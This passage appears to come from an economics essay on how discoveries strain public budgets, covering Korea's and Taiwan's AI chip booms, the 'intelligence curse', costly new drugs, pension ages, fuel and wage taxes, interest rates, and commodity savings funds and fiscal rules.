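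Shin Hyun-song, governor of the Bank of Korea, said the profits "will not disappear into a black hole" and would reach households through taxes, dividends and investment. The central bank's researchers contrast the current gains with those of 2009, 2015–16 and 2020, when Korea's terms of trade improved because imports got cheaper, and households treated the gain as temporary and saved it. Gains from higher export prices tend to raise wages and investment, and people spend more of them. However, domestic suppliers get only 18 won of every 100 won of AI-related exports, about half the average for Korea's five main export industries. Lee (2026), in *Global banks split on Korea's 2027 growth outlook*, reports that the central bank expects consumption to grow by 2.4% in 2027, while the Japanese bank Nomura expects 1.5%.

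If the central bank is right, Dutch disease becomes more likely, because the spending raises domestic prices and wages. Like oil exporters, Korea must choose how fast to bring the money home. Its government plans to put some of the extra tax revenue into a new Future Fund.

### Chips as an unsteady income

The volatility explanation fits Korea better than Dutch disease does. AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, describes Korea in *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026) as highly sensitive to the world technology cycle because memory chips dominate its exports. Memory prices fell so far after the boom of 2021 and 2022 that Samsung Electronics, excluding its subsidiaries, made an operating loss in 2023 and owed no corporate tax on that year's results. The government collected 56 trillion won less tax in 2023 than it had budgeted.

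This time a few foreign customers decide how long the boom lasts. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle account for 75% of the world's AI investment this year. Hong Ji-hee (2026) reports the results of a central bank scenario that combines delayed AI investment, tighter credit and more memory chips from China. Memory prices would be 15% below the main forecast in 2027 and 51% below it in 2028. Growth would be 3.4% instead of 4.1% in 2027, and 2.1% instead of 3.0% in 2028.

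Those figures look mild next to Botswana's recession, but GDP growth leaves out most of the loss. Korea would still produce nearly as many chips but earn half as much for each. The gap between output and income that opened in early 2026 would reopen in the other direction.

Korea's tax revenue shows how dependent a rich democracy can become on one industry. At the top corporate tax rate of 25%, chip profits of 700 trillion won would yield up to 175 trillion, compared with about 337 trillion from all national taxes in 2024. Investment credits and taxes paid abroad will reduce the actual amount. If all other taxes stayed at their 2024 level, chips could supply at most about a third of the total. Korea would still not be a rentier state, because the government would collect most of its revenue from other sources, and the industry needs engineers whom Korean schools and universities have to train.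 But if the government relied on the chip revenue to hire teachers, it would have the same problem in the next slump as an oil exporter.

### Taiwan's other factories

Taiwan's boom looks closer to Dutch disease at first. Its economy grew by almost 15% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, mainly because TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips and other Taiwanese companies build about 90% of the world's AI servers. Storey, an analyst writing for Australia's Lowy Institute, reports that exports other than chips and AI servers have fallen by 40% since 2022. Makers of machinery, metals and chemicals also struggle to match technology companies' wages, as Corden and Neary would predict.

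Storey mostly blames Chinese competitors, and American tariffs have hurt the machine-tool makers of Taichung, in central Taiwan. Most Taiwanese workers are outside the technology industry and earn less than $1,500 a month, and economists there say ordinary pay has grown little. If chip companies had been pulling large numbers of workers out of older factories, wages in those factories should have risen more. Chip companies probably do compete with older factories for engineers and skilled technicians, who could work in either, but only weakly for everybody else.

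Dutch disease is also less harmful when the boom is in chips rather than gas. The original worry was that a country would lose the manufacturing in which it learned new skills, but Korea and Taiwan are expanding one of the most demanding kinds of manufacturing. They could still be harmed by relying on only one kind. About 80% of Taiwan's exports are now AI hardware or related goods, compared with half before the pandemic, and chipmaking skills won't be much use to a town that used to make lathes.

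Korean savers have meanwhile behaved somewhat like the countries that discovered oil. In May, stockbrokers reported that older people were cashing in life insurance and retirement savings to buy chip shares, which are a claim on future profits. Chip shares later fell sharply, and some households lost money before they had received anything from the boom. Shin attributes part of the drop in consumption to the fall in the stock market.

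### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the rentier argument to AI itself. They fear that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, as some oil states have.

Their argument assumes that AI will be able to do most jobs better and more cheaply than people. They expect "pyramid replacement", in which large office-based companies stop hiring entry-level staff, then lay off junior employees when a recession gives them an excuse, and later replace managers and even executives. They accept that regulation, unions and AI's uneven abilities could slow this process. In late 2026 the newest models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so companies are some way from the end of it. But the argument only requires the assumption to come true eventually, and AI is improving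 quickly.

If AI can do nearly everything, income that used to go to workers will go to the owners of capital, energy, land and AI systems. This is much less clear if people remain necessary for even a modest part of the work, because demand for that part would grow as everything else became cheaper, raising the pay of the people who do it.

Governments would then collect their revenue from companies instead of workers. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse has begun when other countries' budgets start to look like those of Norway, where oil provides about 30% of government revenue, and Saudi Arabia, where it provides 75%. In the average rich country, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in 2022. By this measure, Korea's chip taxes are an early example of the shift in revenue, though they come from a shortage of memory chips rather than from machines replacing Korean workers.

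Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people because it pays them to. Schools produce taxpayers, and good pay attracts staff. If that return disappears, they argue, the schools will too. The evidence on rentier states supports this only in part. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had the same incentive but made opposite choices about investing in their people. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensions and medical care for people who will never work again, largely because those people vote, have families who vote, and were promised the money.

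Drago and Laine answer that votes and promises depend on power, which ordinary people would also lose. Oman's rulers shared their oil income because they feared a revolt. A government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would have less to fear, and strikes don't work when nobody needs the strikers' labor. They still think the outcome is avoidable if people get wide access to AI and make their institutions more democratic before the change. Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, is their main example of a country that escaped the resource curse.

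Critics object that AI is not like oil. An oilfield keeps most of its value if its owner does nothing for a year, while an AI company that stops inventing soon has an outdated model worth little. Its owner has to spend revenue on research to stay ahead of competitors, which leaves less rent to live off. The market share that the big American developers have lost on OpenRouter since early 2025 supports this. Some of the rent has instead gone to the makers of scarce chips, and high prices are now drawing Chinese companies into making memory chips too.

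The objection is a good reason to doubt that AI companies will live comfortably off rents, unless one of them gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up. But fierce competition wouldn't help workers whom AI has replaced. It would make AI labour cheaper, which would push wages down faster, and it would leave governments without a rent to tax. Governments would have to rely more on taxing what people buy, which would give them a reason to care whether people had any money. Such a tax would protect ordinary people less if a small group of owners did most of the buying.

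Research on the resource curse can't show how far this would go. It suggests that countries with honest courts and established democracies use windfalls better than others, which is encouraging for the rich countries where AI companies are based. But every rentier state in the data still needed soldiers, doctors, clerks and engineers, even when it didn't need their taxes.

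## Discoveries that strain the budgets of richer states

Most rich countries sell too many different things for one cheap substitute to ruin their exports. Their governments are exposed because the cost of their promises depends on what scientists discover. They have promised many citizens pensions for life and medical care, including treatments that nobody had invented when the law passed. They also tax particular things, such as petrol and wages, that a discovery can make less important. And they owe large debts, which they must refinance at whatever interest rate investors demand.

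Whether the extra income from a discovery lets a country afford the bill later, as people usually argue, depends on when that income arrives and who receives it.

### A cure at $84,000

In December 2013 the American company Gilead Sciences began selling Sovaldi, a pill for hepatitis C, at $84,000 for a standard course. Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly damages the liver. The older treatment took 24 to 48 weeks, cured 40% to 65% of patients and had such harsh side effects that doctors told many people to wait for a better one. Sovaldi and the drugs that followed it cure about 95% of patients in 8 to 12 weeks.

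Much of the bill went to Medicaid and Medicare. Medicaid insures Americans on low incomes, and the states share its cost with the federal government. Medicare is a federal programme, mostly for people over 65. A US Senate Finance Committee investigation published in 2015 found that Medicare spent nearly $8.2bn on Gilead's hepatitis C drugs in 18 months, before rebates. At least 27 state Medicaid programmes gave Sovaldi only to the sickest patients. In 2014 Medicaid spent more than $1bn on the drug and treated less than 2.4% of enrolled patients who had hepatitis C, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *US Congressional Study Finds Excessive Profit-Seeking In USD84K Hepatitis Drug Sovaldi* (2015). At the same cost per patient, treating all of them would have taken more than $40bn. Nearly every state has to balance its budget each year, so it couldn't simply borrow that money and wait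 for the benefits.

Gilead's own analysis had shown that a lower price would let more patients get the drug, but the company offered Medicaid programmes extra discounts of only about 10%, and only if they lifted all their restrictions. Prices fell once Gilead had a competitor. AbbVie's Viekira Pak reached the market a year after Sovaldi at a slightly lower list price, and Express Scripts, which manages drug purchases for insurers and employers, made Viekira Pak its customers' preferred treatment. Gilead then agreed to large discounts with other big buyers. The average negotiated discount rose from 22% in 2014 to 46% in 2015, according to HCV Guidelines' *Overview of Cost, Reimbursement, and Cost-Effectiveness Considerations for Hepatitis C Treatment Regimens*. Roebuck (2022) estimated in *Impact of Direct-Acting Antiviral Use for Chronic Hepatitis C* that by 2021 Medicaid was paying about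 80% less than Sovaldi's launch price. By 2024 no state limited treatment to the sickest patients.

### When a cure pays for itself

Curing hepatitis C saves money because the patient no longer needs treatment for a failing liver. Truffer and Pelzer, government actuaries who work on Medicare and Medicaid, estimate in *Estimated Impacts of Proposed National Hepatitis C Elimination Program* (2024) that a Medicaid patient with hepatitis C cost $18,800 on average in 2021. They assume that treatment lowers this yearly cost by 8% in the first year afterward, 27% in the second, 34% in the third and 40% in the fourth and fifth, and that the saving then shrinks to 8% by the ninth. The savings total about $46,000 over ten years, ignoring interest and rising medical prices.

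In 2021 Medicaid spent $709m after rebates on hepatitis C drugs for about 39,000 people, or roughly $18,000 each. At that price, the savings from treatment cover the cost of the drug during the fourth year. At about $45,000, which is 46% below the launch price, they take ten years to do so. At the launch price of $84,000, they cover little more than half the cost in a decade. At least for Medicaid's budget, Sovaldi therefore did not pay for itself within a decade at its 2014 price, but by 2021 prices had fallen enough for hepatitis C drugs to do so.

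The savings also need to reach whoever paid for the drug. If a state cures someone of hepatitis C at 60, about 40% of the ten-year savings will go to Medicare, because that person turns 65 halfway through. The savings come late, too. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2024) estimated that doubling the treatment rate in Medicaid for a few years would cost the federal government about $4bn over a decade and save $7bn, mostly in the last five years. These figures leave out the cost of finding patients. If Congress paid for the treatment through its annual spending bills, budget rules would require CBO to count the spending but not the Medicaid savings. Roll Call's *Cassidy's hepatitis C bill delayed over CBO score* (August 2026) reported that a disappointing cost estimate had held up a bill to expand treatment.

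Louisiana and Washington tried to solve the problem in 2019 by paying a fixed price for as many hepatitis C drugs as their Medicaid patients needed. In Louisiana the number of people treated rose by 450% in the first quarter and then fell steadily. In Washington the number was already falling, and the contract did nothing to stop the decline. Price was no longer the main obstacle to treatment. As many as 40% of people with hepatitis C don't know they have it, and someone has to find and test them before they can be treated.

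Competition brought the price of a cure down within two years. If AI helps several companies find similar drugs at about the same time, the expensive period could be even shorter. But if AI produced cures for ten common diseases in one year, states would face ten such periods at once, each with a backlog of patients.

### Drugs that patients keep taking

GLP-1 drugs, such as Ozempic, Wegovy and Zepbound, are currently straining health budgets. Companies first developed this class of drug for type 2 diabetes and then found that it also causes substantial weight loss. Medicaid's spending on these drugs rose from about $1bn in 2019 to almost $9bn in 2024, before rebates, according to *Medicaid Coverage of and Spending on GLP-1s* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy research organisation. Medicare spent $27.5bn on them in 2024, also before rebates (KFF, *What to Know About the BALANCE Model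 for GLP-1s*, 2026), even though the law forbids it to cover drugs used only for weight loss.

State Medicaid programmes must cover GLP-1 drugs for diabetes but can choose whether to cover them for obesity. *Medicaid Coverage for Obesity Medications* (Wing, Lo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that covering them for obesity cost about $2.7bn a year after rebates across the 17 states that had ever done so by mid-2025. California, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and South Carolina ended this coverage on 1 January 2026. Weight-loss prescriptions in those states fell from 2,914 per 100,000 Medicaid members in the last quarter of 2025 to 421 in the next quarter, an 84% fall relative to states that kept their coverage. *Four states end weight loss drug coverage* (Gray, 2026) reports the researchers' estimate that between 175,500 and 526,600 fewer people filled these prescriptions. Massachusetts has since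 dropped weight-loss coverage from its Medicaid programme and decided to drop it from its state employees' health plan (Kuznitz, 2026, *MLK III, others implore Mass. to reconsider decision to slash GLP-1 coverage*).

Hepatitis C treatment ends after three months of pills, but people who stop taking GLP-1 drugs usually regain weight. In one trial they regained on average about two thirds of what they had lost. The payer therefore has to keep paying to maintain the benefit. *CBO Estimates Medicare Coverage of Weight-Loss Drugs*, from the budget research group CRFB, reports CBO's estimate that letting Medicare cover the drugs for obesity would add $38bn of drug spending between 2026 and 2034 and save $3bn on other care. Each dollar spent would save 8 cents, compared with about $1.75 for hepatitis C treatment in CBO's larger scenario.

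Prices have fallen since that estimate. From July 2026 to the end of 2027, Medicare is buying the drugs for some patients with obesity at $245 a month through a temporary programme called the Medicare GLP-1 Bridge. At that price, treating a million patients costs $2.9bn a year, of which the patients pay $600m. Even if the lower price halved the $38bn, the savings would cover only about a sixth of what remained. The government wanted the private insurers that run Medicare's drug plans to take over the coverage in 2027, but too few volunteered, apparently because they had made similar calculations.

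Nine years may be too short to see all the benefit, since heart disease and diabetes take decades to develop. Thinner and healthier people might also work more and pay more tax, an effect that CBO usually leaves out of its cost estimates. But for now, the claim that these drugs will pay for themselves in the public budget is weak. It would be much stronger if generic versions lowered the price, as should happen after the main American patents on semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy, expire in the early 2030s.

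### Three more years of life

A successful medicine can also raise public spending by keeping people alive. CBO notes that people cured of hepatitis C would draw retirement benefits and use public health insurance for longer. The largest estimate of this kind comes from *Global Financial Stability Report* (Oppers, Chikada and colleagues, 2012), a study for the International Monetary Fund. It estimated the cost of keeping everyone over 65 at their old standard of living if people lived three years longer than expected.

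Forecasts of life expectancy made 20 years ahead in Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United States were too low by three years on average. Forecasters had kept assuming that progress would slow down. One study used this error to estimate the cost of people living three years longer than expected, with pensioners needing 60% to 80% of their pre-retirement income. At 60%, the yearly cost of supporting older people in rich countries would rise from 5.3% of GDP in 2010 to 11.1% in 2050 even if people lived only as long as forecast. Three extra years of life would add another 1.5 points. The total extra cost over the four decades, converted to its 2010 value, would be about half of one year's GDP in rich countries and a quarter in emerging economies.

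Those are costs to society as a whole, and households and companies would bear some of them. If governments bore them all, public debt would rise from its 2010 level to about 150% of GDP in Germany and the United States and 300% in Japan. The size of the surprise is also uncertain. Life expectancy in Britain and the United States rose much more slowly after about 2011, and some later forecasts turned out too high. An AI-driven discovery that slowed ageing would make forecasts too low again, perhaps in a few years instead of twenty.

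Something similar has already happened to a small group of investors. In the 1980s and early 1990s, people dying of AIDS sold their life insurance policies. The buyer took over the premiums and collected the payout when the patient died, so a patient with less than six months to live might get 80% of the policy's value. In the mid-1990s, new drugs turned HIV into an illness people could live with for decades, and investors had to keep paying premiums on policies that might not pay out for forty years. Oppers and colleagues estimated that investors lost roughly 20% or more, and the trade in AIDS patients' policies soon disappeared.

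### Pensions that adjust by themselves

Higher income can pay for longer lives if people spend part of the extra time working. Someone who works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85 gets 20 years of pension for 45 years of work. If that person lives to 88 instead, retiring at about 67 keeps the same ratio of pension years to working years, with two of the three extra years going to work and one to retirement. Oppers and colleagues recommend linking the retirement age to life expectancy for this reason.

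Several countries have written such a rule into law. The Netherlands raises its state pension age by eight months for each extra year of life expectancy. Denmark's parliament reviews the age every five years, and in 2025 it approved a rise to 70 from 2040. Sweden adjusts the size of the pension instead. It records each worker's contributions in an account and, when a generation reaches retirement, divides each account by a number based on that generation's life expectancy. An account of $300,000 spread over 20 years pays $15,000 a year, and over 23 years about $13,000, ignoring interest. Taxpayers' costs hardly change because pensioners receive less each year.

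The United States has no such link. Its full retirement age is 67 for everyone born since 1960, and Congress would have to pass a law to raise it. Raising a retirement age can be difficult. In France, a 2023 law to raise the minimum age from 62 to 64 caused months of strikes, and parliament suspended it in late 2025.

Even the automatic rules suit slow change better than a sudden discovery. Denmark gives 15 years' notice, so a treatment that arrived in 2029 could not affect the pension age until about 2045. Sweden sets its divisor once for each generation and doesn't revise it if a new drug later adds five years to the lives of people already retired. Sweden's second safeguard slows the yearly increase in all pensions when the system owes more than it owns, but this spreads the cost over workers' future pensions too.

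The effect on public finances depends as much on the kind of discovery as on the pension rule. A drug that kept 65-year-olds as fit as today's 55-year-olds would let them work and pay taxes for longer, and could improve public finances if the pension age rose too. A drug that prolonged life by adding three years of dementia care would worsen them, whatever the retirement age.

### Taxes on fuel

Britain's fuel duty raises about £25bn a year, roughly 2% of government revenue, from a fixed charge on each litre of petrol or diesel. A discovery that lowered the oil price would reduce an oil exporter's revenue but not Britain's fuel duty receipts, which might even rise slightly as people drove more. Those receipts fall when drivers give up liquid fuel.

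Britain would lose its fuel duty gradually even if every car sold from tomorrow were electric, because cars last about 14 years on British roads. Revenue would fall by roughly 0.06% of GDP a year. Cheap synthetic petrol would probably not reduce revenue, since the government could charge duty on it at the pump. The loss would be abrupt only if batteries became so cheap that people scrapped working petrol cars to buy electric ones.

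In this case too, governments can recover the lost revenue if politicians are willing to tax drivers, who have more money because driving costs less. In November 2025 the British government announced a charge of 3 pence a mile on electric cars from 2028, about half of what a petrol driver pays in duty. The United States has been less willing to act. Its federal petrol tax has stayed at 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, and Congress has topped up the fund for roads from general taxes since 2008.

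### Taxes on wages

Wages are a much bigger source of revenue than fuel. Personal income taxes, which fall mostly on pay, and social security contributions bring in about half of tax revenue in the average rich country. In December 2025 the IMF and the University of Virginia brought together about 50 economists, AI experts and IMF staff to discuss what AI might do to public finances and the wider economy over five years. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues published the results in April 2026 in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*.

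The participants assumed that AI could do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. In one scenario, regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slowed its use. In the other, companies adopted it quickly almost everywhere. Both scenarios reduced income from wages and raised spending on people who had lost their jobs, and these effects were much larger with rapid adoption. The participants thought higher taxes on companies would make up only part of the loss, because companies can move and countries compete to attract them. They expected the problem to be worst in countries that mainly buy AI services from abroad. The exercise did not estimate the lost revenue. It records what informed people thought would follow from a strong assumption, and is not a forecast.

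To see how large the loss could be, suppose wages are 60% of a country's income and the government takes 35% of them, while profits are the other 40% and it takes 20%. Its revenue is then 29% of national income. The table shows how revenue changes when AI moves income from workers to the owners of AI systems, and how much every income in the country would have to grow to restore revenue to its old level.

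| Income that moves from wages to profits | Revenue (% of original income) | Growth needed to restore revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 0% |
| 5 points, to owners at home | 28.3 | 3% |
| 5 points, to owners abroad | 27.3 | 6% |
| 20 points, to owners at home | 26.0 | 12% |
| 20 points, to owners abroad | 22.0 | 32% |

The 5-point shift is about as large as the worldwide fall in the labour share between 1975 and 2012. If AI raised national income by even 1% a year, a country that owned its AI companies could recover that loss in three years. The argument that growth will cover the loss is therefore convincing for modest automation. It is least convincing when AI takes over many jobs without making the economy much more productive, perhaps because energy, construction or human approval still limit output. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the experts took such bottlenecks seriously.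 The table leaves out extra spending on unemployed people, which would raise the growth needed in every row.

A country whose AI profits go abroad has the hardest time, because its government can't easily tax them. It begins to resemble the mineral exporter, although it loses revenue through its own companies' purchases. This is one reason for the proposals to tax AI profits and share the proceeds between countries.

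Falling wages would also make raising the retirement age a weaker response to longer lives. Raising it to 67 helps a pension system only if employers want to hire 66-year-olds. If AI took over many jobs while medicine added three years to people's lives, governments would need a source of revenue other than taxes on work to pay for both.

### Interest rates that rise before the growth

Expectations about a discovery's effects can raise a government's costs before the discovery has changed anything. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise at once if investors came to expect very fast growth from AI.

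The reasoning starts with savers. Somebody who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. With fewer people saving and more borrowing, the interest rate has to rise until enough of them are willing to lend. Economists usually write this as

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth

where impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it next year, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to someone who is getting richer. If impatience is 1%, θ is 1 and people expect growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If they come to expect 4%, it is 5%. Fear of an AI catastrophe would have a similar effect, as there is little point in saving for a future that may not come. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore treat low real rates as evidence that investors expect neither explosive growth nor disaster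 soon. Barhoumi and colleagues likewise found little sign in current rates that markets expected extremely fast growth in the near term.

The argument assumes that savers expect to share in the growth. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs would probably save more, which would push interest rates down, and people who expect a longer retirement might do the same. These are reasons to doubt the size of the effect, but a boom would also make companies borrow heavily to build data centres and factories, which would push rates up however much workers save.

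Higher rates matter to a government because of how its debt grows:

change in debt = (interest rate − growth rate) × debt + deficit before interest

Suppose a country has debt of 100% of GDP and refinances an eighth of it each year. If interest rates rise by 2 points, the government pays the new rate on debt worth only 12.5% of GDP in the first year, which costs an extra 0.25% of GDP. The extra cost grows by the same amount each year and reaches 2% of GDP in the eighth, when the government has replaced all its old debt. Over the eight years it adds up to 9% of GDP, not counting interest on the extra borrowing. If the country refinanced a third of its debt each year, as the United States roughly does, the extra cost would reach 2% of GDP in the third year.

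If the government paid a real rate of 1% before the change and the economy grew by 2%, its debt would fall by 1% of GDP a year as long as the budget balanced before interest. With a rate of 3% and the same growth, debt would rise by 1% of GDP a year. If growth then reached 4%, debt would fall at the old pace again, but the government would still owe the extra 9% of GDP. At 6% growth, it could pay that off in about three years.

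Growth therefore pays the bill if it arrives soon and in the country that owes the money. The second condition is harder to meet, because investors can lend anywhere and interest rates tend to rise together, while the gains from AI may go mostly to a few countries. Italy or Japan could face American interest rates without American growth. To stop its debt from rising as a share of GDP, a country with a 3% interest rate and 2% growth would have to collect 1% of GDP more than it spent, excluding interest payments, whereas earlier it could have spent 1% more than it collected. Exporters that had just lost their revenue to a substitute would face the same higher rates when they borrowed.

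The expectation could also be wrong. If investors decided after four years that the fast growth was not coming, rates would fall, but the government would already have refinanced half its debt at the higher rate and would keep paying it until those bonds came due.

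## Savings funds, fiscal rules and insurance for exporters

A state that has just lost its main export revenue has to pay a lot to borrow, so governments that depend on a commodity try to prepare while its price is high. They save some of the income, limit how much of it they spend, or pay somebody else to bear part of the risk. Savings can cover the whole loss until the price recovers, but if it never does, they only give the government time to cut spending and find new revenue.

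The exporting state in the first worked example had a budget of $800m and lost $360m a year to a substitute. Ignoring interest, a savings fund of $1,080m would let it keep its budget at $800m for three years by drawing $360m a year. It could instead spread the same money over five years, drawing $360m, $288m, $216m, $144m and then $72m.

| Year | Spending if the fund covers the whole loss ($m) | Spending if withdrawals shrink each year ($m) |
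|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 800 | 728 |
| 3 | 800 | 656 |
| 4 | 440 | 584 |
| 5 | 440 | 512 |
| 6 | 440 | 440 |

The state spends $3.72bn over the six years under either plan, but the first ends in a sudden cut of $360m, while the second spreads it over five yearly cuts of $72m. A government can save much of the $72m by not replacing people who retire and by postponing building projects. To cut $360m, or 45% of its budget, in one year, it would have to stop paying a large part of its staff.

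The first plan is better only if the price recovers within three years. If a government starts cutting in the second year and the price then recovers, it has cut $216m more than it needed to, but that money is still in the fund. If it waits and the price never recovers, the fund is empty when it has to make the largest cut. The gradual plan is safer when a government can't tell whether the loss is temporary or permanent.

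### Telling a slump from a lasting fall

Governments usually can't tell whether a commodity price shock will be brief or lasting. The IMF's *Review of the Compensatory Financing Facility* (2004) summarises research on how long these shocks last. For most commodities, the average half-life is over five years, meaning that more than half of the price change remains after five years. For changes in the terms of trade, the half-life is under four years in half of the countries studied, but in a third the changes never fade. How long a slump has already lasted doesn't help predict when it will end.

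Even a temporary slump can exhaust a large fund. If the state's loss halved every five years, it would fall from $360m in the first year to $313m in the second, $273m in the third and $238m in the fourth. The $1,080m fund would run out during the fourth year, even though the price had been recovering throughout.

It should be easier to tell whether a price fall is permanent when a discovery causes it than in an ordinary slump. If factories can make a substitute for $55 a tonne, the price won't return to $100 however long the government waits. But finance ministers would rather believe the fall is temporary, and a weak world economy can make that seem plausible. Botswana faced competition from lab-grown diamonds and weak Chinese demand at the same time, after using up most of its savings.

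### Norway's fund

Norway deposits the state's net income from oil and gas in the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests it abroad. Each year the government withdraws enough to cover the deficit in the rest of its budget. Under a 2001 guideline, withdrawals should, over time, match the fund's expected return after inflation, so that the fund lasts. The government initially estimated that return at 4% and has used 3% since 2017.

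Norway's oil fund has grown to almost 23 trillion kroner, or more than $2 trillion (Poslovni dnevnik, *Četiri milijuna kruna po stanovniku*, 2026). The government planned to spend 608.4bn kroner, or 2.7% of the fund, in 2027 (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026). A budget deal in November added 7.4bn kroner to that (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026).

Norway is therefore unusually well protected against a permanent loss of oil income. If oil became worthless, the fund would receive no more deposits, but 3% of its 22.5 trillion kroner is 675bn a year. That is more than the government plans to withdraw, so it could keep withdrawing the planned amount indefinitely. The country would still lose the jobs in its oil industry and the tax on those workers' wages.

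Few exporters could copy Norway's fund. At a 3% return, the state in the example would need a fund of $12bn, or 25 years of its entire mineral revenue, to replace $360m a year permanently. Norway was already rich when it made its first deposit in 1996, and ordinary taxes paid for most of its public services. A state that relies on a mineral for 60% of its budget can't save that income for 25 years without closing schools and hospitals.

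The fund has also replaced part of Norway's dependence on oil with dependence on share prices. It pays for more than a quarter of government spending, and the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026* says this makes the budget more vulnerable to a sudden and lasting fall in the fund's value. In 2025 the value fell from above 20 trillion kroner in February to just under 18 trillion in April, then recovered.

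If the fund lost 40% of its value and never recovered it, a 3% withdrawal would be about 405bn kroner, some 200bn less than planned. That shortfall is roughly 9% of all government spending. Under the guideline, the government is meant to adjust over several years, and a cut spread over five years would be less than 2% of spending a year. The ministry also aims to withdraw only 2.7% in normal times, to leave room for larger withdrawals in a crisis.

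The guideline has been less effective at restraining spending in good years. The fund has more than doubled in value since the start of 2020, so the same percentage now allows much larger withdrawals. Withdrawals rose from 410bn kroner in 2024 to a planned 579bn in 2026, while the percentage rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%. The IMF (2025) concludes that the rule has served Norway well, but that a new percentage alone would not be enough to control spending that grows fastest in good times.

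### Chile's copper rule

Chile, whose government had once depended on nitrates, set up a fund for copper income in 1985. In 2001 it adopted the structural balance rule, a fiscal rule that ties spending to what the government would earn in a normal year:

permitted spending = taxes in a normal economy + copper revenue at the long-run price − target surplus

A panel of outside experts estimates the average copper price over the next ten years. In the example, suppose the panel put the mineral's long-run price at $100. If the price rose to $130, the government would collect $240m more than usual and save it. If the price fell to $70, it would collect $240m less and withdraw that amount from its savings. A 2006 law created two funds, one to steady the budget and one for future pension costs.

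The rule was instrumental in saving a large part of the copper windfall of 2005 to 2008, according to *Chile's Fiscal Rule as Social Insurance* (Engel, Neilson and Valdés). Copper sold for more than $3 a pound for most of that time, while the panel's estimate for the 2008 budget was $1.37. President Michelle Bachelet had a low approval rating in June 2008, which *A solution to fiscal procyclicality* (Frankel, 2019) attributes largely to resentment that the government would not spend the windfall.

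Copper fell to about $1.40 a pound by December 2008. During 2009 Chile's government withdrew about $9bn of the $20bn in its stabilisation fund and spent it on tax cuts, public works and payments to poor families. President Michelle Bachelet left office in March 2010 with an approval rating of roughly 80%. By the end of that year copper cost more than $4 a pound.

To spend that much, the government in effect abandoned the rule, which allowed only a smaller deficit. That probably made sense in a severe recession, and the government had the money only because it had followed the rule earlier. But later governments found it hard to return to a balanced budget. Public debt rose from about 4% of GDP in 2007 to about 40% in 2023, and after the Covid-19 pandemic the stabilisation fund held only about $2.5bn.

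Kumhof and Laxton (2009) tested the rule in an IMF model of the world economy and found that it performed well if policymakers cared more about steady inflation than about steady output. A government that spent more aggressively in slumps could make output steadier, but its finances would swing much more. The copper price shocks in the model came from changes in foreign demand, so the results are less useful for judging how the rule would perform if a substitute for copper emerged.

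A permanent fall in the price could empty the fund if the panel lowered its estimate too slowly. Suppose the experts averaged the past ten years' prices. When the mineral fell to $55, their estimate would drop by only $4.50 a year, and permitted spending by $36m a year. The government would withdraw $324m, $288m, $252m and $216m over four years, emptying the $1,080m fund. Spending would then have to fall by another $216m at once. Chile's experts forecast future prices rather than averaging past ones, but they have been slow to lower their estimates. For the 2015 budget they kept their estimate of the long-run copper price at about $3 a pound, but copper averaged about $2.50 that year and $2.20 the next.

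### Funds that governments emptied or bypassed

Nigeria created its Excess Crude Account in 2004 to save the extra income earned when oil sold for more than the price assumed in the budget. The account held more than $20bn in late 2008 and less than $4bn by mid-2010, although oil had recovered to more than $70 a barrel by then. No law protected the money, and state governors argued that the constitution entitled them to a share of it. The account was nearly empty when the oil price collapsed in 2014.

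Chad's savings fund for future generations was required by law, and the World Bank acted as an outside enforcer. The Bank had helped to finance the country's oil pipeline on condition that a tenth of the government's direct oil income went into the fund. The government abolished the fund in early 2006 so that it could spend the money immediately, partly on security. The Bank suspended its lending, but oil prices were high, and Chad repaid its pipeline loans ahead of schedule in 2008.

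A government can also leave its savings fund untouched but send new revenue elsewhere. From 2005 Venezuela put much of its oil income into a separate fund called Fonden, which the president could spend without parliament's approval. Chile gave a tenth of the state copper company's export sales to its armed forces under a law it repealed only in 2019. Borrowing can also undo saving. A state that borrows $100m at 8% and puts it in a fund earning 3% loses $5m a year and is no better prepared.

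The closest cases to a permanent loss are two small Pacific states whose phosphate ran out. In Kiribati, British administrators began putting phosphate taxes into a fund in 1956. Mining ended in 1979, when phosphate supplied about half of the government's revenue. The country became poorer, but the fund has helped pay for the budget ever since and is now worth more than a year's GDP. Neighbouring Nauru had much more phosphate and was briefly one of the richest countries in the world per person. Its trusts lost most of their money through heavy spending and bad investments, including property deals and a London musical. Both governments knew decades in advance that the phosphate would run out, whereas a government facing a sudden discovery would not have that warning.

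### Mexico's yearly oil insurance

Mexico has insured its oil revenue against price falls every year for more than two decades. The government buys put options, which give their owner the right, but not the obligation, to sell something at a fixed price (Jain Family Institute, 2023). If the average oil price over the year is below the fixed price, the banks that sold the options pay Mexico the difference. Otherwise they pay nothing and keep the fee Mexico paid for the options.

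Mexico spent just over $1bn, or about $4.40 a barrel, on options that insured 230 million barrels of oil at $57 each for 2010, according to *Mexico hedges oil price at $57 in 2010*. If oil had averaged $47, the options would have paid $2.3bn. It averaged more than $57, so they paid nothing.

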